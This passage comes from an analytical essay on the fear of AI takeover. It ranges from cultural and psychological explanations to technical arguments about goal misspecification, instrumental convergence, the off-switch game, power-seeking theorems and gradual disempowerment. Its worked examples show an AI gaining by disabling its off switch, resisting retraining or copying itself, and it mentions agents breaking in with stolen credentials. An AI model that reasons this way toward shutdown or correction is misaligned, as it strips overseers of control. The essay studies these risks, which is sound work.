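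Older stories fit Chiang's idea unevenly. A company manufactures the robots in *R.U.R.*, and Cyberdyne builds Skynet, but Colossus is a government project from start to finish. Stories of this kind also appeared in a country without private corporations. In the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" (1958), small machines that copy themselves end up killing their inventor. (Dneprov did give the inventor an English-sounding name.)

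Chiang's comparison is more useful as a warning about who will build the machines. Two of Alexander's readers raised related ideas that don't depend on anyone projecting. One replied that corporations are the most likely builders of powerful AI, so anyone worried about AI should worry about what corporations want. The other mentioned the novelist Charles Stross, who calls corporations "slow AI" and uses their history to guess how the faster kind might behave.

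### Slaves and rivals

Some scholars trace the revolt in these stories to slavery. Kanta Dihal, who also worked on the British survey, argues in *Enslaved Minds* that people have always dreamed of a life of ease, and that those who achieved it did so by exploiting the labor of an underclass. Intelligent machines could provide the same ease without the guilt. But if a machine has a mind, its owner is again in the position of a slaveholder, with the same reasons to be afraid. Dihal compares *R.U.R.* and the film *Blade Runner* (1982) with the history of slave revolts, and suggests that a machine with a mind might be as justified in rebelling as human slaves were.

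The vocabulary supports her view. Čapek's "robot" comes from *robota*, the unpaid labour that peasants in the Czech lands owed their landlords until 1848, only 42 years before he was born. *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing Humans* points out that engineers have long called a controlling device the "master" and the device it controls the "slave". It also describes two mechanical sentries in a twelfth-century French romance that turn away visitors without noble blood, so the idea of a machine servant is far older than the factory.

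If masters are the ones who fear a revolt, people who identify with the slaves might enjoy the prospect. *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?* (Mudede, 2024) gives an example from 1983, the year before *The Terminator*. In "Clear", a track by the Detroit duo Cybotron, the machines rise up and erase everything human, to celebratory music. One record doesn't prove much, however.

The test is hard to take further because nearly every society that wrote stories about artificial servants also had slaves or serfs. The history of slavery can't explain why the fear grew in 1960 or 2023, but it may explain why people imagine a revolt rather than a breakdown. Skynet fits the comparison with slaves poorly, though, because it doesn't complain about its work and attacks when its owners try to switch it off.

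Psychologists have looked for the cause of the fear in how people react to machines that seem to have minds. *Feeling robots and human zombies* (Gray and Wegner, 2012) divides having a mind into "experience", the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear, and "agency", the capacity to plan, act and exercise self-control. It reports three small experiments in and around Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which people rated from 1 to 5 how uneasy something made them.

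In the first experiment, 120 people watched a twelve-second video of a robot that showed either its humanlike face or only the wiring at its back. The face made them slightly more uneasy (1.77 against 1.32), and people who saw it also thought the robot more capable of feeling. In the second, 45 people read about an imaginary supercomputer. A version that could feel hunger and fear scored 3.27 for unease, while one that could plan ahead and act independently scored 1.36, about the same as a computer that was merely powerful (1.22). In the third, a man who could not feel anything unnerved people more than a man who could not plan or set goals.

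This weakens the case for explaining the Skynet fear by people's sense of the uncanny, because the computer most like Skynet, the one that planned and acted by itself, hardly bothered anyone. But nobody had told the participants that it controlled missiles, and feeling uneasy about a machine is different from expecting a war. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) later ran four online experiments with descriptions of new robots. They also found that robots with feelings were the eeriest, but in their experiments robots that could plan were eerier than robots that were only tools.

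*Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) examined something closer to the fear of machines taking control. Americans watched a video of robots doing various tasks. Some learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. Those who thought the robots could disregard commands found robots in general more threatening and were more opposed to robotics research. The study measured both "realistic" threats, to jobs, resources and safety, and "identity" threats, to people's sense that humans are special. Both helped explain the opposition, but realistic threats often explained more of it.

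Wounded pride therefore explains part of the fear, though probably the smaller part. The experiment also can't separate a dislike of independent machines from a dislike of disobedient ones, because its robots were both independent and disobedient. People can be wary of a strong machine that can ignore orders without being mistaken about its mind.

The fear grew after ChatGPT began to hold conversations in 2022, which fits the idea that humanlike minds are the main trigger. But that idea doesn't explain why Samuel Butler worried about steam engines.

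### Who gains from the story

Film studios earn money from killer machines, and newspapers know that a picture of a metal skeleton attracts readers. AI companies may gain from the fear too. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims but presents them as a threat instead of a promise. A critic who warns that a product will soon outwit humanity agrees with its advertising about how clever it is. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast with Vinsel, introduces such talk as what people say "when they're selling something".

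A sincere critic can spread the hype as effectively as a salesman, so none of this requires a conspiracy. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel has since complained about academics who denounce the harm technology does but study whatever is fashionable, even if hardly anyone uses it yet.

People who gain from the fear can amplify it, but they didn't create it, and their influence explains its return much better in recent years than in earlier ones. Butler wasn't selling machines when he wrote about them in 1863. When Norbert Wiener warned about learning machines in 1960, Arthur Samuel of IBM, the leading computer manufacturer, replied that there was nothing to fear. Even today the fear also hurts AI companies, because some people use AI less after hearing the warnings. The press hasn't consistently promoted the fear either. The *New York Times* articles that Fast and Horvitz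 studied were more often optimistic than pessimistic.

### Control that really changes hands

None of these explanations depends on machines having gained control of anything, but machines have gained control in some areas, such as air defence and missile warning.

Falk (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, finds this kind of transfer in Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*, a poem from the 1590s. Artegall, the knight of justice, has an iron servant called Talus, who thrashes lawbreakers with a flail. Talus is completely obedient but has no judgement, so Artegall must supervise him, and at one point has to stop him from killing everyone in the country where they have landed. Supervision is tiring, and Artegall starts sending Talus to do things that Artegall would rather not do or see himself. In the end Artegall rules an island too large to watch over, and sends Talus out alone to punish people.

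Falk, a literary scholar, thinks that public debate suffers from "Frankenstein Syndrome", a fascination with superhuman machines that escape control, and that this distracts people from the stupid machines they already obey. He mentions autopilots, which keep planes on course but cause pilots to lose their skill. Talus, the iron man in Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*, never rebels either, yet by the end he decides what happens to whoever he meets. If Falk is right, people who fear Skynet have noticed a real loss of human control but are wrong about how it happens.

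If this is the cause, the fear should appear when machines take over important decisions, and people should worry about those decisions in particular. For each of four periods of prominent warnings, the table lists the machines of the time and the average American unemployment rate.

| Period | Warnings and stories | What machines had begun to do | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–66 | Wiener's article, the novel *Colossus* | Guide air defence | 5.5%, then 3.8% |
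| 1983–84 | *WarGames*, *The Terminator* | Assess missile attacks | 9.6%, then 7.5% |
| 2014–15 | Musk, Hawking, Gates | Recognise speech and images much better | 6.2%, then 5.3% |
| 2022–23 | Warnings after the release of ChatGPT | Write and hold conversations | 3.6% in both years |

Unemployment was lower at the end of the first three periods than at the start, and low throughout the fourth. The transfer explanation fits the two periods of nuclear fiction best, because the stories are about the decisions that computers had begun to influence. In both periods, the films came after the machines. The explanation fits 2014 less well, because the warnings then were about machines that did not exist yet.

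There is always some new machine to put in the third column, so a table like this is easy to get wrong. Transfers of control that frightened few people are just as important. In the mid-1990s American mortgage lenders began letting software approve loans, and by about 2010 computers were doing more than half of the country's share trading. Neither change caused anything like the alarm of 1983 or 2023. Both affected many people, but they were much harder to notice than missile warnings or talking computers, and someone could usually reverse a bad decision.

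Incidents seem to affect the fear less than one would expect. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 shaped the atmosphere of *WarGames*, but polls that used the same questions before and after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed only small changes.

### Is the fear weaker in Japan?

Many people believe that the Japanese are not afraid of robots. The usual explanation is that they grew up with friendly ones, such as Astro Boy, a comic-book hero from the early 1950s, and that the Shinto religion allows objects to have spirits. If this were true, it would suggest that the fear depends on the stories people know, and it would count against the idea that people everywhere are reacting to the same transfer of control.

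The evidence for the contrast is poor. Francesco Ferrari and colleagues describe a study of 900 Japanese people who watched videos of humanlike robots in everyday situations and wrote down their thoughts. Many feared that people would use the robots for evil, or that the robots would threaten human relations, human identity and humanity in general. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of 467 people in seven countries, about half of whom came from online groups for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Japanese respondents were less positive about robots than their reputation suggests, and the Americans were the most positive.

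Some Japanese stories also show robots as a threat. *Nobita and the Steel Troops* (1986), a children's film about the robot cat Doraemon, is a strong example of Dihal's argument. In the film, a robot army comes to Earth to capture humans as slaves because its planet has abolished slavery among robots and needs someone else to do the work.

Japan would be a poor test of whether the fear is Western, because the Japanese have watched the *Terminator* films too. *Imagining AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2023), a collection about how different cultures picture intelligent machines, notes that Hollywood's stories dominate ideas of AI in the English-speaking West and beyond. But the worry about control isn't a Western invention. Falk mentions old traditions of writing about self-moving machines in China, India, Greece and Israel, and says that writers had considered since ancient times that such machines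 might escape human control.

China offers a clearer contrast with the United States. Lewis remarked on Chinese optimism about technology, and a 2024 Ipsos survey supports him. In China, 83 percent of respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. However, the question was about products, not about machines taking control, and online surveys in China tend to reach richer, urban people. If the difference is real, it counts against Winner's explanation, because Chinese citizens have less say over technology than Americans do. It fits Lewis's better, since people whose incomes have risen quickly alongside new technology may find the disruption easier to forgive.

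### Why an explanation is not a refutation

Most of these explanations can be true together. For example, computers take over part of a nuclear warning system, a screenwriter turns this into a revolt because stories about servants have long ended that way, and a newspaper prints the picture because it sells. A reader who already feels ignored by companies and governments then finds it convincing. SFRA Review's *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) similarly argues that stories about AI are often also about slavery, capitalism or labour. They can still help readers judge whether a fear about AI is plausible.

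Lewis's view is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that machines take control from people. He wrote that people write the algorithms and will decide how to use them, which would leave machines no means of taking control. Melman would have agreed that people remain in charge. But a company or a general can decide to rely on a machine and later find that decision very hard to undo, as Artegall might have discovered if he had ever tried to govern without Talus.

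Lewis and Chiang both explain the fear and then dismiss it, or nearly dismiss it. Alexander objected to this step most of all. He wrote that his psychiatric practice had made him wary of telling people that they were projecting. In his example, a patient says that her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist decides that she secretly hates them herself, and the husband turns out to be abusing them. He also showed how easy such explanations are to invent by making up one for black holes, which are real. In it, physicists imagined objects that suck up everything around them because physicists were sucking up the universities' money. Some of Alexander's readers thought he had misread Chiang, who in their view was mainly attacking capitalism and could be right about it even if AI is also dangerous.

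Lewis's better argument was that earlier alarms had proved false. He wrote that people had feared evil robots since 1920 and mass unemployment from computers since 1964, and that neither had come about. That record is a good reason to doubt the next dated prediction, but it is weaker evidence about machines that can do things no earlier machine could. Lewis himself conceded that the past doesn't always predict the future.

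The causes of a fear affect how much we can learn from it. If old stories or wounded pride would make people afraid of intelligent machines whether or not the machines were dangerous, the number of frightened people is very little evidence of danger. People's calm is also weak evidence of safety if they have simply got used to their machines.

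## Would a machine have to think ill of humans to take control from them?

A machine would not have to think ill of humans to take control from them. The main technical argument for a sudden loss of control requires a capable system with a goal, people who might stop it before it reaches that goal, and a way for it to get around them. The argument holds equally well whether the system despises people, likes them or has no opinion about anything. The 1984 film, in which Skynet sees people as a threat, is therefore closer to this argument than the version of the story in which the machine judges people inefficient.

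Whether the argument succeeds is another matter. Philosophers were still finding holes in it in 2026, and some of the holes are large.

### The argument beside the film

The argument has four steps:

1. People build a system that plans ahead and chooses actions by how much they help with a goal.
2. The goal differs from what people intended, and nobody notices in time.
3. People could switch the system off or retrain it, and then the goal would probably fail, so the system has a reason to prevent this.
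4. The system is capable enough to succeed.

"Goal" and "reason" are loose terms when applied to a machine. Here they mean only that the system compares the likely results of its actions and picks the action that scores best. A chess program has a reason to protect its queen in this sense, although nobody thinks it has feelings about the piece.

| Element | In the first two films | Does the argument need it? |
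|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | The turning point of the story | No. The system only has to predict what a shutdown would do to its task |
| Hatred or contempt | Skynet sees people as a threat; the contempt comes from the popular retelling | No |
| A goal | Presumably defence, though nobody states it | Yes, and it must differ from what people intended |
| Resistance to shutdown | The attempted shutdown sets off the attack | Yes, but as a conclusion: it follows from having a goal |
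| Access to weapons | The armed forces connect them to Skynet | No, though the system needs some means of getting its way, such as money or access to other computers |
| Speed | Skynet decides in a microsecond | Partly. People must notice too late, either because the system is fast or because it hid its plans |
| Robot bodies | They hunt the survivors after the missiles have landed | No |

The technical argument does not need most of the film's most dramatic elements. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, Eden (2016) complained that critics kept attacking the plots of films as if researchers had proposed them. He wrote that nearly all careful accounts of the danger reject the spontaneous robot uprising and expect harm to come from indifference. His example of a malevolent machine is Skynet, though "malevolent" describes how Skynet conducts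 the war better than why it starts one.

### How a system gets the wrong goal

Developers usually train a modern AI system rather than writing a goal into it. They score its behaviour and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, but the score may reward the wrong thing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which is critical of the argument, gives some well-known examples. One simulated agent lost points for every unwatered tomato it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick, so it learned to turn the brick over instead.

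Norbert Wiener's bottle factory had the same fault. The instruction to maximize productivity was at least clear, and the machine followed it until the factory's owner went bankrupt.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its training is scored correctly. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. Collecting keys was useful during training, so the agent learned to pursue keys as well as chests. When the researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees in a place with so many that chopping as fast as possible worked well. In other surroundings it destroyed the forest. In each case, two different goals produced the same behaviour in training, and the agent learned the one its developers didn't want.

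The film doesn't show which of these mistakes Skynet's makers made, if either. Perhaps they told it to eliminate anything that endangered the country's defences, and forgot that its operators could endanger them by switching it off. Or perhaps only enemies tried to disable it in its war games, so it learned to treat anyone who tried as an enemy.

Thorstad accepts that some of these mistakes will escape detection, since even current systems are difficult to interpret and a system with a bad goal could have a reason to hide it. But he does not accept that they will be catastrophic. A system that gives slightly too much weight to whether people drink green tea also has the wrong goal, but it is not dangerous.

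### Why many goals give a reason to avoid shutdown

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the case with a chess robot. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) begins by asking what harm such a robot could do. Without special precautions, Omohundro answered, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from his website, addresses the usual reassurance that "we can always unplug it". An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that selects actions by the number of games it expects to win will select those that keep it plugged in. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding this, but that members of his audiences had stood up red in the face to shout at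 him.

Suppose a system scores 1 if it finishes a task and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 10 percent chance that somebody will switch it off before it finishes, and otherwise it is certain to finish. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it can disable the switch without penalty, its expected score is 1.0. A system that always takes the higher expected score will disable the switch. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or sorting invoices, and it doesn't depend on any opinion of humans.

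The system gains only 0.1 by disabling the switch, so a penalty of 0.2 for touching the switch would be enough to protect it. But the developers would also have to think of every other way around the switch, such as running a copy on another computer or sending the operator home early. They could instead award the full point for a shutdown. The system would then expect 1.0 in either case and have no reason to resist, but it would also have no reason to keep the switch working. If they awarded more than a point, the system would have a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by alarming the operator.

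Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the point by arguing that some intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this "instrumental convergence". Survival is one such goal, at least for an agent whose final goal lies some way in the future. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the machine feels. He pointed out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want.

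He also thought that survival might matter less to software than to people. A program that can copy itself loses little when somebody deletes one copy, provided another copy keeps pursuing the same goal. It would lose much more if somebody changed the goal. A system with a final goal therefore has a reason to resist retraining as well as shutdown, which would make mistakes harder to correct. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 philosophy paper whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes this step, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

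### The off-switch game

In a BBC talk in 1951, Alan Turing mentioned the possibility of keeping machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off.

Their game has two players, a human and a robot that acts on her behalf. The robot tries to do what is best for her but isn't sure what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

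Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot doesn't know which, but the human does.

- Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

The robot should wait, even though it thinks the action is probably good. The extra 4 comes from what the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot always gains by leaving the switch in place if the human judges correctly and the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The switch helps the robot because the human presses it only for good reason. The robot would learn nothing from lightning that cut the power at random, and it should protect itself against that.

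The robot gains nothing by waiting for a person's decision if it is already certain that its action is good for her. Suppose it is sure the action is worth +10 to her. If she never makes mistakes, it expects 10 whether it acts or waits. If she wrongly stops it one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9. The robot then does better by disabling the switch, and it does so because it expects this to benefit her.

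Whether an uncertain robot should wait for the human's decision depends largely on how often she is right. In the first example, if she is right 70 percent of the time about good and bad actions alike, waiting is worth 3, which still beats acting at once. At 60 percent it is worth 2, no better than acting at once. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot does better to wait only if the human is right more often than its own best guess. A robot that is 99 percent sure would therefore override somebody who is right 95 percent of the time. This would be sensible if the robot's confidence were justified, but could otherwise be disastrous.

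Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. A defence computer that was certain of its mission might treat its panicking operators like the toddler, as people who should not be able to switch it off.

Later work has kept the main result and examined its conditions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates her preferences to the robot, which uses them to estimate what she wants. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. But developers can't simply make robots as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a tradeoff between making a robot too sure of itself to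 accept correction and making it ask so often that it is of little use. In the original game, the robot lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from, so the problem may be worse for more capable systems.

The game also leaves out two difficulties. First, it makes the human the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could find out in some other way, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. The second difficulty seems more serious for anyone who hopes to use the game as a safety plan. The game assumes that the robot is already trying to serve the human, but a robot that had learned to collect keys would have no reason to consider her opinion.

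### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published an article called "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that animals want to survive and dominate others because evolution shaped them that way, and that machines have no such history. The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly argued that intelligence is the ability to reach goals, and that wanting to rule other people is a particular goal that happens to be common in our species.

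Bostrom partly agrees with this. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. One of his examples is a superintelligent machine that only wants to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He also borrowed Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke about old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently assumed that a giant insect would find a human woman attractive. People who expect a computer to be power-hungry by nature make the same mistake of attributing human desires to something that isn't human.

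An agent with no wish to dominate anyone could still have a reason to disable its off switch, as the invoice sorter does. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, likes to say that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In an online exchange with LeCun in 2019, he argued that a robot built only to fetch coffee would disable a person who might switch it off, even if it had no hatred or survival instinct. LeCun replied that one would have to be extremely stupid to build a powerful machine with such a goal and no safeguards.

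The two disagree less about machines than about whether engineers will design them properly. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* sides with LeCun, and holds that properly designed systems have conditional goals that people control from outside. That may be true, but the argument is about systems that aren't properly designed. LeCun is right that the coffee robot is a caricature and that safeguards are an ordinary part of engineering, but a small mistake can leave a gap in them. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to seal off its test environment properly, even though it had every reason to do so.

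Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects specifically to Omohundro's example of a chess robot. A chess program searches through positions on a board, and its goal has no meaning outside them. No amount of computing power would lead it to defend its power cable, because the positions it searches don't include one. This is a good objection if the robot is an ordinary chess program, but it applies much less well to AI agents, which can read about their own circumstances and run other programs.

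### What the theorems prove

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once suggested that a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, might turn the whole planet and everyone on it into computers. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used mathematics to investigate whether such worries come only from treating machines as if they were human.

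They describe the world as a set of states, each with a reward, and the agent as a perfect planner that always earns as much reward as possible. In their example, the agent stands at a junction where it can go left, go right or shut down. The shutdown state leads to no other state. The room on the right has two places where the agent can stay indefinitely, and the room on the left has only one.

The power of a position, on their definition, is how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible goals:

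Power = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of (V − R)

V is the best total reward available from that position onwards, and R is the reward for the present state, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't control it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The fraction in front turns the total over time into roughly a reward per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. Each of the two places to stay on the right has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the better one, and the larger of two random draws averages 2/3.

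The main result is that most reward functions favour keeping options open. To see why in a simpler case, suppose an agent will end up permanently either switched off or in one of three rooms, and its goal is a ranking of these four outcomes. Of the 24 possible rankings, six put being switched off first and 18 put one of the rooms first. Three-quarters of the possible goals therefore give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, although survival isn't part of any of them.

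This answers the charge of anthropomorphism, but only for agents like the one in the theorem. Alexander Turner himself later criticized how people use the result. In May 2023 he added a note to the post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, which had presented the theory to other researchers. He called the theory beautiful and correct in its narrow claims, but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people intend. He objected that it gave an unrealistic picture of reward. In training, reward strengthens whatever behaviour earned it, and the finished system may never seek reward at all, let alone perfectly.

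Later theorems come somewhat closer to real training. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to a much broader class of decision-makers, and in 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered goals that an agent might have learned in training. Many different goals can fit the same training, as in the example of the keys and chests. Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

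Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. Designers could replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and there are still three rooms, ten of the thirteen possible favourites are in Dreamland, so most goals would now send the agent there for good. If the counting is reliable, the danger is therefore easy to remove. But an intelligent agent would more likely notice that one way of counting sheep is much like another, which would mean that the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

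Thorstad adds that nobody acquires values by shuffling them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If someone swapped the values he places on these outcomes, he would rob her, and with blackmail and murder added to the list, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he was likely to become one, because his upbringing made some values far more likely than others. He expects good training to do the same for a machine.

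I find this persuasive as a criticism of the theorem, but the argument's defenders can reply that parents have had much more practice raising children than developers have had training machines. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains that defenders can argue that training is difficult enough that nobody should be very confident, before releasing a capable agent, that it has removed every tendency to seek power. This doesn't require them to claim that a machine's goals will be random. Tarsney doesn't defend the argument about training himself, and says it is unclear how hard the problem will be.

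### How much power would be enough?

A machine that avoids shutdown is still far from controlling the world. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that their agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad thinks the argument depends mostly on this unproved conjecture.

Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control. The first claim doesn't establish the last. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries, which generally want power but do not generally destroy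 all their competitors.

There is also some doubt about what it means to help with a goal. Bostrom's thesis relies on this idea, and Sharadin says in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that it needs an account of its own. Disabling the switch raises the invoice sorter's chance of finishing from 90 to 100 percent, which clearly helps. Seizing the power grid might raise it only in the tenth decimal place. A pure maximiser would seize the grid even for that gain if doing so had no drawbacks, but there would almost always be some.

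In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis on an imaginary agent with random desires. He found that the agent tends to leave less to chance, to preserve its desires, and to prefer choices that leave it more choices later. But he concluded that these biases give at best weak support to the prediction of a catastrophe. An agent that wants to keep its options open might prefer to leave humanity alone, because a world without people offers fewer options.

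In his reply to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, Tarsney wanted to defend what he called a grain of truth in the idea of convergence. He defined power as the range of outcomes that an agent can bring about. More power in this sense tends to be more attractive to agents with random goals. However, we can't always say which of two positions is more powerful. An agent that is happy with almost anything mainly wants protection against a few terrible outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants better odds of a few wonderful ones. We can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing which kind it is.

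The uncertainty mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can satisfy almost any goal. Tarsney expects the argument to be much less predictive in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful agents have rivals, and where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life. Gaining power also doesn't have to mean taking it from others. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings.

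This makes weapons more important than the table suggests. A system can have a reason to avoid shutdown without having missiles, but giving it missiles improves its chance of winning and so strengthens its reason to try. Skynet would have had a much weaker reason to fight if it had not controlled weapons.

### Systems without a fixed goal

All of this assumes an agent that consistently chooses the option with the highest expected score. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the standard argument that any sufficiently capable system must choose this way. An agent might have such a strong aversion to seizing power that it would refuse even when seizing power had the highest expected score. Tarsney notes that if we knew nothing about an agent's goals, an attraction to power would be just as likely as an aversion. But developers can train for the aversion, and they know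 something about the agents they have trained.

Language models fit the assumption particularly badly. During pretraining they learn to predict text written by many people with different aims, and afterwards they do what each user asks. It is not obvious that they have any goal that lasts between conversations.

They also understand instructions much better than the tomato agent did. Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours to speed up medical trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, a model he admitted was far from the best, and it refused, replying that its aim would be to save lives and end suffering. He thinks the old examples of badly specified goals depend on very simple systems, and that a model trained on almost all areas of human knowledge is unlikely to take such an instruction literally.

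This objection has gained the most strength since 2012, when Bostrom could more easily imagine a machine that planned brilliantly but couldn't understand what people meant. But a good answer in a conversation shows only that a model knows what people would want, not what it will do after six hours of work on a task, with a command line and a score to improve. The agents that broke into Hugging Face logged in with stolen credentials, though they could very probably have explained why nobody should do that.

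As Tarsney points out, developers also build language models into agents. Such an agent may have a goal only for the length of a task, but that is long enough for the calculation with 0.9 and 1.0 to apply. The goal gives the agent a reason to keep running until it finishes the task, though not to spend years preparing to overthrow humans. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges that it is still an open question whether the systems now in use treat shutdown as something to avoid at all, and that only experiments can settle it.

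## Could humans lose control because they are slower and costlier than machines?

Humans could lose control even if no AI system ever resisted being switched off. When machines make decisions faster and more cheaply than people, employers, armies and governments have a reason to remove people from one decision after another, until nobody is left who could correct the result. Of the technical arguments, this is the closest to the version of the Skynet story in which machines try to eliminate humans for being inefficient. In this argument, though, other people make the judgment, and they judge only how well humans do a particular job.

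Software companies were already removing people from some decisions in 2026. It is much less certain that this leads to a permanent loss of control, because the full argument holds only if machines replace people in nearly every kind of work.

### What institutions need people for

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by asking why economies and governments serve people at all. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. The other, which they consider easier to overlook, is that institutions can't run without people. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want, so companies make those things. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70 percent of the economy, and for over a century about 60 percent of national output has gone to pay for labour.

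States need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep the police on his side, because officers can refuse orders and have families among the people they control. If he used machines to break up demonstrations, he would not have to worry about those family ties.

If machines do this work instead, people lose bargaining power that they may never have noticed. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", countries whose governments live on income such as oil revenue. These governments need less tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. Norway is one exception. It has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, but it was already democratic when it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily.

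Kulveit and colleagues worry less about people coming to depend on machines, which was Samuel Butler's fear, than about institutions no longer depending on people. Their argument avoids the gap in Butler's, because a government that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to listen to them.

Competition drives this loss of control. A company that insists on human oversight may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country that insists on it may fall behind its enemies. If people expect machines to do a job soon, fewer of them train for it, which leaves fewer people able to do it and adds to the pressure to use machines. Attempts to help can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people have enough to live on, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

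Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people are comfortable and still vote, but politicians rely on AI systems to write and interpret laws that hardly anyone understands. In the worse one, people can no longer afford land and energy because machines use them more profitably. Governments might then treat human decision-making as "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized". That phrase resembles the popular retelling of Skynet, but people could adopt such a policy themselves, long before any machine had views of its own.

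### Getting what we measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published an earlier version of the argument, *What failure looks like*, in 2019. He thought machine learning would make it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure, and that goals they can't measure would lose out. For example, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime. An automated police service scored on the number of reported crimes could improve its score by preventing crime, but also by making crimes harder to report.

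People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures. As the systems became more complicated, however, people would need other automated systems to find the failures, and those would have measurable goals too. Countries that slowed down would fall behind. Christiano expected many people to get richer for a while and to disagree about whether anything was wrong, so they might never all agree that there was a problem.

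The second half of his post is closer to the argument about instrumental goals. Training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while that helps them. A general might then give an order and find that the automated army ignores it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on this, because in their version humans could lose control even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked.

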